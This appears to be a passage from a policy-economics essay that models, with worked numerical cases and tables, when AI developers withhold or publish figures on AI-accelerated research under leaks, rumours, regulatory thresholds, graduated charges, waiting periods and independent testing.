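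Readers of Anthropic's reports sometimes know that they are taking them on trust. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August document a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". A reader with the extreme skepticism Milgrom describes would presume the opposite. But thezvi had a reason for trust, since Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, including an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with biological weapons. Openness about mistakes is some evidence of openness in general, though disclosing a gap in filters reveals little about how fast research is going.

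### What exposes hidden figures

Leaks can make silence riskier, but they do not always increase disclosure. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider add leaks to Dye's model in *Information Leaks and Voluntary Disclosure*. A leak may reveal a hidden value, or only that the manager is withholding information. The second kind hurts more, because investors assume bad news. In 2020, for example, leaks suggested that Apple's iPhone 12 was running late, and investors speculated about a delay of several months until Apple announced a delay of a few weeks.

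Suppose there is no regulator, a developer has a figure with probability 0.9, and half of all hidden figures leak before the developer can respond. If leaks reveal only that a figure exists, the cutoff for publishing falls from 0.240 without leaks to 0.206, so developers publish more. If leaks reveal the figure itself, the cutoff rises to 0.299 and developers publish less, because a silent developer without a leak looks more likely to have measured nothing and outsiders value it more highly. Ebert and colleagues find that making leaks more likely reduces disclosure while leaks are rare and increases it once they are common enough.

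Their model has no regulator, and adding one weakens the effect of a leak that reveals only that a figure exists. Without a regulator, an unexpected leak like this would halve the price of a silent developer, from 0.240 to 0.120. With the regulator in the worked case, it would lower the price only from 0.436 to 0.426, because the developers hiding a figure now include strong ones. Investors who learn that a company is keeping its speedup secret should therefore worry much less if they know it also has a regulator to avoid.

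Outsiders may also hear false rumours. Libgober and colleagues study news that is either accurate or pure noise. In their model, investors distrust good rumours about a silent firm, because a firm with good news would have published it. A better rumour can even lower the firm's price.

A regulator makes some good rumours believable. In the worked case, suppose everyone is certain that the developer has a figure, and a rumour about it has an even chance of being accurate. If the rumour puts a silent developer at 0.95, readers dismiss it, because a developer with that figure would have published. If it puts the developer at 0.8, readers would expect silence, so they raise the chance that the rumour is accurate to 60% and their estimate of the developer's figure to 0.643, and the regulator acts. A rumour of 0.7 brings the estimate only to 0.583, which is too low for the regulator to act. Rumours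 are therefore most dangerous to developers in the upper part of the band, from about 0.73.

Incidents lead to questions as well as news. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar demanded information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones. An incident can show what a model can do, but rarely how much faster the company's research has become.

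Employees are better placed to reveal that. Anthropic's policy gives regular-clearance staff the unredacted Risk Reports, lets them report violations anonymously, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Circulating the full reports this widely makes a leak more likely. SB 53 also legally protects employees who take evidence of danger to the authorities.

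The effect of evaluators who work inside a company depends on what they may publish. METR published its own estimate of Anthropic's pace in November, which in effect revealed the figure. A reviewer bound by confidentiality may be able to disclose only that the omissions matter. That resembles a leak of the figure's existence, and it does little to change the band of withheld figures once the model includes a regulator. If evaluators always published the figure, a developer could not withhold it.

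### Testing for a gap

Published results could contradict the model's prediction. If a regulator acts at a known threshold, results should be common just below it, missing just above it, and present again further up. The gap should widen when a legislature raises the penalty. In the worked case, raising C from 0.45 to 0.50 moves the upper end of the gap from 0.856 to 0.987 and the lower cutoff from 0.406 to 0.487. There is no gap when C is below about 0.424, so a new penalty could also create one.

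The most informative part of the gap is where it starts. Dye's model predicts that weak news is missing, but no break at K. In Kumar and colleagues' model, managers withhold a middle range of news whose position depends on what investors expect. If legislators moved K and the start of the gap moved with it, neither model would explain the change.

Even under ideal conditions, the test needs more data than exist. If nobody withheld anything in the worked case, about a quarter of all results would fall between 0.6 and 0.856. It would take 11 independent published results, all outside that range, to bring the probability of such a gap arising by chance below 5%. In the partial equilibrium, developers publish only about a third of the time, so it would take more than thirty developers with a figure to produce those 11 results. Only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. The findings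 that Anthropic published between June and November 2026 are not independent, because they all come from one developer whose capability was rising.

Developers also choose their own measures. Anthropic has reported a staff poll, the share of research that Claude leads, and a multiple of an earlier pace, while OpenAI has reported agent workdays and experiments per researcher. Nobody can put these on one scale. A developer above the threshold on one measure could instead publish another on which it was still below, leaving no gap in the record. Rapid progress could also produce a gap when nothing was withheld, because a developer that published twice a year might jump from well below the threshold to well above it between reports.

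The model predicts a gap in disclosures just above a threshold only if the threshold is public and stable and crossing it would hurt the developer. In late 2026, no threshold for AI acceleration meets all three conditions. The clearest is Anthropic's doubling threshold, which the company wrote, clarified after five weeks and can change again. Anthropic's published figures have risen toward it, but no law penalizes crossing it, so the model does not yet predict a gap there.

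A comparison within one company needs less data. An evaluator who sees a developer's internal figures can check whether the developer leaves out more, and reports later, once it passes a threshold. Anthropic can publish a Risk Report between three and six months after the last one, so it would be worth noticing if its reports came early while results were below a threshold and late once they were above it. METR has already made one such comparison, for August. Repeating it on both sides of a threshold that carried a penalty would show what the developer left out, which outsiders can only infer from published results.

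## How the design of a rule changes what is disclosed

No law yet penalizes a developer for crossing a threshold of AI acceleration, so legislators can still choose how such a penalty would work. In the disclosure game with an opponent, that choice determines how much developers publish, and a harsher penalty can lead the regulator to act against fewer developers.

### The size of the penalty

The table keeps the worked case's threshold K of 0.6 and varies the regulatory cost C. It leaves out the fragile equilibrium.

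| C | Price of silence | What developers withhold | Share of types that stay silent | Chance that the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | none | nothing | 0% | 40% |
| 0.43 | 0.349 | 0 to 0.349 and 0.600 to 0.779 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.45 | 0.406 | 0 to 0.406 and 0.600 to 0.856 | 66% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 0.487 | 0 to 0.487 and 0.600 to 0.987 | 87% | 1% |
| 0.55 | 0.494 | 0 to 0.494 and 0.600 to 1 | 89% | 0% |

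Full disclosure is an equilibrium in every row, but it is the only one when C is below about 0.424. Between 0.424 and about 0.506, there is also an equilibrium in which developers hide a band of news but still publish very strong news. At about 0.506 the band reaches the top of the scale, and above that value every developer over the threshold stays silent in this second equilibrium.

Raising the penalty C further then changes nothing. Investors overpay the weak silent developers by P²/2 in total, where P is the price of silence, and underpay the strong ones by 0.32 − 0.4P. Setting these amounts equal gives P² + 0.8P − 0.64 = 0, which doesn't depend on C, so P stays at 0.494.

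A regulator with a penalty of 0.42 finds and acts against every developer above the threshold, but with a penalty of 0.55 it may find none. If the market settles on partial disclosure, a developer that doesn't yet know its own figure expects to keep 0.332 under the lower penalty and 0.5 under the higher one, so it would have a reason to lobby for the higher penalty.

### The level of the threshold

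The next table keeps C at 0.45 and moves the threshold.

| K | What developers withhold | Share of types that stay silent | Chance that the regulator acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0 to 0.447 and 0.500 to 0.897 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0 to 0.406 and 0.600 to 0.856 | 66% | 14% |
| 0.63 | 0 to 0.360 and 0.630 to 0.810 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.70 | nothing | 0% | 30% |

All developers publish at both the highest and lowest thresholds in the table. At 0.70, any developer above the threshold is valuable enough that it would rather publish and lose 0.45 to the regulator's action than be valued at readers' estimate for silent developers. At 0.40, staying silent can trigger the regulator. Suppose readers start by estimating a silent developer at the average, 0.5. That is above the threshold, so the regulator acts against silent developers, and most developers publish. The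 few that stay silent are weak enough on average to bring the estimate down to 0.308. The regulator then leaves silent developers alone, so strong ones start hiding again, and the estimate rises to 0.383 and then 0.417. This is above 0.40, so the regulator acts again, and every developer below the threshold publishes to show that it is below. The estimate then falls towards 0.400, and in the end no developer stays silent.

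With K at 0.4, this happens whenever C is 0.4 or more. If C is between about 0.283 and 0.4, developers can still withhold a band of news. At C = 0.35, for instance, they can hide news below 0.346 and between 0.400 and 0.696. Suijs charted the combinations of K and C that allow partial disclosure in the same uniform case.

More generally, a very harsh penalty forces everyone to publish if the threshold is below the average developer's capability, but can silence everyone over the threshold if it is above the average. This result is hard to apply because legislators would need to know how capability is distributed among developers, and a developer's position relative to the average changes within months. A low threshold also obliges the regulator to act against most of the industry (60% of types at K = 0.4), which few governments would want to do.

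### Charges that rise gradually

The gap exists because a developer at 0.599 loses nothing and one at 0.600 loses 0.45. A regulator could instead impose no loss at the threshold and a loss that grows with capability above it. Let n(y) be what a developer keeps after this loss when readers estimate its capability at y. If the loss grows by less than one unit for each unit of value, n(y) always rises with y, so unraveling occurs again.

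1. Suppose some types stay silent, and let P be their average. Each of them keeps n(P).
2. A type above P that publishes keeps n(y), which is more than n(P). So no type above P stays silent.
3. If no silent type is above the average of the silent types, they must all be equal. A silent group therefore cannot contain two different types.

Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, relies on the same condition in a model where the cost of disclosing may rise with the news. The main results hold as long as value minus cost still rises with the news.

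With a charge of 0.9 per unit above 0.6, a developer at 0.6 keeps 0.60, one at 0.8 keeps 0.62 and one at 1 keeps 0.64. Because nobody hides, the regulator collects slightly more on average (0.072) than it does from the sudden penalty of 0.45 in the main partial equilibrium (0.065).

If the charge is much steeper, developers can again withhold news, but in a different range. When the charge rises by two units for each unit above the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which developers withhold everything below 0.462 and everything above 0.738. They publish news just above the threshold, where the charge is small, and hide the strongest news.

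The charge also has to apply to silent developers, based on the level readers estimate for them. Suppose K is 0.4 and a charge of 0.9 per unit applies only to published figures. Then every developer below 0.9 can stay silent, investors pay 0.45 for a silent developer, and only the top tenth publish.

### Waiting periods

In Parekh's summary, the waiting period that Amodei proposes would start when a new model is "significantly more capable". With a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days, the delay would jump from nothing to at least 60 days once a model met that description.

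Whether the wait costs enough to open a gap depends on how much of a developer's price moves with its speedup figure. At K = 0.6, C has to reach 0.424, or about 71% of what investors pay a developer at the threshold. A developer that can keep selling its model during the wait is unlikely to lose that much. But if only a tenth of its price depends on the figure, a loss of about 7% of its total value is enough. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that account, a 7% loss seems possible.

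Under Amodei's plan, an agency could extend the wait, so a developer can't be sure how much it will lose. Suppose it loses 0.2 from the first wait and another 0.4 from an extension. Its expected loss reaches 0.424 when it thinks an extension is 56% likely. The possible extension affects disclosure only if a published figure would prompt it. If the agency instead decides after examining the model itself, the risk of an extension is the same whether or not the developer publishes, and only the first wait gives the developer a reason to hide the figure.

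A fixed wait also rewards a developer for dividing its progress into small steps. If a law required 75 days for any model at least 20% more capable than the last, a developer could train two models, each about 10% better than the one before, and never wait. A wait of 3.75 days for each percentage point would come to about 75 days either way. It would also start near zero and rise with capability, so it would act like the gradual charge as long as each extra day cost the developer less than investors paid for the progress that added that day. Amodei compares his wait to a reactor's control rod, which operators can lower gradually, so the comparison suits a graduated wait better than a fixed one.

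Anthropic's voluntary wait has a lower trigger and is less burdensome. It covers "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate as a safety measure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The wait adds a negligible burden to disclosure because Anthropic decides for itself when it applies.

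### Compulsory reporting and independent tests

Mandatory risk assessments work differently from either kind of penalty. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei wants developers to complete one before they train a model or use it internally. As with the duties in state law, the burden falls on every covered developer and doesn't affect the decision to publish. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) says sensitive material could go to evaluators or regulators without being published, so the regulator would learn things the public might not. If that material included the speedup figure, unraveling would work again, as it does whenever the regulator already knows a developer's capability.

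A reporting duty needs a loss for developers that ignore it. An independent test can have the same effect by catching some of the developers that hide their figures. Suppose the test flags a silent developer above the threshold with some probability, never flags one below it, and reveals the figure of any developer it flags. For K = 0.6, the table shows the probability of being caught, or the loss for silence alone, needed to make the withheld band disappear.

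| C | Chance of being caught | Loss for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 22% | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 56% | 0.084 |
| 0.55 | 81% | 0.155 |

A crude test is enough when the penalty for capability is moderate, because each strong developer it removes from the silent group lowers the market's valuation of those that remain and gives them more reason to publish. Harsher penalties require a better test. The losses for silence look small on this scale, but 0.027 comes to about $4.4 billion for a developer worth $100 billion at the threshold. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so it would have to rely on the reputational damage from breaking the law.

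Legislators also have to decide who must report. Xue concludes that when disclosure is costly and there is no opponent, a law should require firms to disclose only sufficiently bad news. Investors can then infer that a silent firm's news isn't terrible, so firms with middling news no longer pay to prove it.

Such a duty can backfire when the model includes a regulator. In the worked case, if the law compels developers below 0.1 to publish, investors pay more for silent developers, and the withheld band grows from 0.600–0.856 to 0.600–0.997. If the law compels developers below 0.2 to publish, the band disappears, because the remaining developers would average 0.6 even if they all stayed silent, and the regulator would act against silence. Strong developers can avoid regulation by staying silent only if enough weak developers are silent too. This supports requiring a report even from a developer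 with little to disclose, as SB 53 does.

Even when a rule requires disclosure, the developer or its assessor keeps a good deal of discretion, including over what the report covers. The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would have developers test for set catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency with power to act. Quartz (2026) lists AI-accelerated AI development among the framework's four risks. Hot Air's summary of the tests in Amodei's November essay doesn't mention it, and names biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national-security risks. A developer could satisfy a law requiring those tests without anyone testing how fast its research was going.

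Another design choice is how to measure capability and check developers' claims. Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposed federal framework gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure capability, define thresholds or set up assessors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside groups can do much auditing yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that anyone could clearly verify. If she is right, the chance that a test catches a developer may be too low to close the gap, and governments should first require companies to publish the underlying evidence.

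Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes two candidates for vetting models before release, the federal testing body CAISI and private verification organizations. Either would let safer models through, and once a model has passed, its developer can publish any figure about it without fear of the regulator. But a check at release misses models that a company uses only for its own research, which is where AI acceleration happens. The power that Amodei proposes would extend to internal training.

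Even a clearly stated rule may be hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to train its next model, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as the safety research exempt from its 14-day wait. It also points out that Anthropic's October 26 prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Because securities law makes a false statement in a prospectus legally risky, the filing gave outsiders better evidence of the delay than the essay did a month later.

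### When the threat is a disclosure rule

In Suijs and Wielhouwer's article, the regulator threatens to make firms reveal more. Two firms compete for one investor's money. Before knowing whether the firm will succeed or fail, each manager chooses how accurate its public report will be, from no better than a coin toss to completely accurate. The investor puts everything into the option with the best expected return, which may be a safe asset. The regulator can impose complete accuracy on both firms, at a cost that investors eventually pay, and does so only if investors would gain more than that cost.

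Suppose success pays 20%, failure pays nothing, each firm succeeds with probability 0.4, and the safe asset pays 5%. The investor earns 8% on average with uninformative reports and 14.6% with perfect ones. Regulation that makes reports perfect is therefore worth imposing if it costs less than the difference, 6.6 percentage points. The outcomes below assume that managers are fairly averse to risk and start with uninformative reports.

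| Cost of regulation, in percentage points | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6.6 or more | the threat is not credible, and reports stay uninformative |
| 5.0 to 6.6 | both firms make their reports equally accurate, and the regulator holds back |
| 1.8 to 5.0 | only one firm has to publish an accurate report to stop the regulator |
| below 1.8 | the regulator imposes full disclosure |

At a cost of 5.6 points, both firms publish reports that are right about 60% of the time. This raises the investor's return to 9%, just enough that regulation would add no more than it costs. Suijs and Wielhouwer call this a symmetric equilibrium.

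At a cost of 4 points, the reports have to be right about 77% of the time, and a symmetric equilibrium is no longer possible. At that accuracy, the investor would avoid any firm with a bad report, so each firm would gain by being slightly more accurate than its rival and winning the investor whenever both reports were good. In the asymmetric equilibrium, one firm publishes at 77% and the other publishes something vaguer. The investor backs the accurate firm if its report is good, which happens about 45% of the time, and otherwise backs the vaguer firm. The vaguer firm gets the money more often, although its rival has prevented regulation for both. Each firm may wait for the other to go first, so self-regulation can fail.

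When success is more likely than failure, the more open firm has the advantage and may publish everything. Investors can then do better under the threat of regulation than under regulation itself, because they get most of the information without paying for enforcement.

Suijs and Wielhouwer illustrate their argument with cases but do not test it. American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities in the early 1990s, when the Securities and Exchange Commission threatened to act, but not enough to prevent further rules in 1996. Hedge funds did not become transparent enough to avoid new laws in the United States and Europe, although a former head of the commission had warned them in 2007. In the Netherlands, a regulator required that 75% of property funds join a self-regulation scheme, but five years of talks produced no agreement. Suijs and Wielhouwer also suggest that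 companies may have disclosed voluntarily before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 in order to prevent regulation, although economists have taken that disclosure as evidence that companies needed no rules.

The threat of a mandate makes silence less attractive, which counteracts the threat in Wagenhofer's model that deters developers from publishing strong figures. In the worked case, the withheld band disappears if the prospect of a mandate lowers a silent developer's payoff by 0.027 or more. But a mandate would apply to the whole industry, so each developer considers only how much its own silence adds to the threat. If one company's disclosures are enough to satisfy legislators, the others can stay quiet. Anthropic's index and its cooperation with METR might be an example, although its share offering explains them at least as well.

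### Disclosure and prevention

The analysis above treats more disclosure as the goal, but many safety rules have another purpose. Amodei, for example, wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. A rule that did this might still be good even if it left a gap in the published record.

A rule with a gap can prevent some harm. In the worked case with C = 0.45, the regulator acts against the most capable 36% of developers above the threshold. This prevents about 42% of the harm above the threshold if harm is proportional to capability, and about 59% if harm grows with the fourth power of capability. At C = 0.55, the regulator acts against no developers and prevents none of the harm.

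Penalties also deter developers from crossing the threshold, which the model leaves out because it takes capability as given. Suppose a developer could reach 0.8 but can choose to stop just short of 0.6. It keeps nearly 0.60 if it stops and publishes, 0.406 if it goes on and hides, and 0.35 if it goes on and publishes, so it stops. If enough developers did this, there would be no published results just above the threshold because no developer had capability in that range. Outsiders could mistake this deterrence for concealment.

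A gradual charge that guarantees disclosure is a weaker deterrent than a sudden penalty. It restores unraveling because a more capable developer always keeps more, but this also means that developers still gain by becoming more capable. Under the charge of 0.9 per unit, a developer that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 keeps an extra 0.02 instead of 0.2, so it will stop only if the additional research costs more than 0.02. Legislators who want both disclosure and deterrence could combine a sudden penalty with compulsory reporting to the regulator, so that hiding the figure from the public no longer protects the developer. However, this would strengthen the incentive not to measure the speedup at all.

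The objection is weaker for laws whose purpose is to gather evidence. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Ziosi and colleagues describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma between acting early, which may entrench bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law has companies disclose the evidence behind their practices so that later policies can rest on it. A gap in what they disclose would defeat that purpose. Developers know that legislators may use these reports to write later penalties, so they may already count an expected C when deciding what to put in a report that carries almost no C itself.
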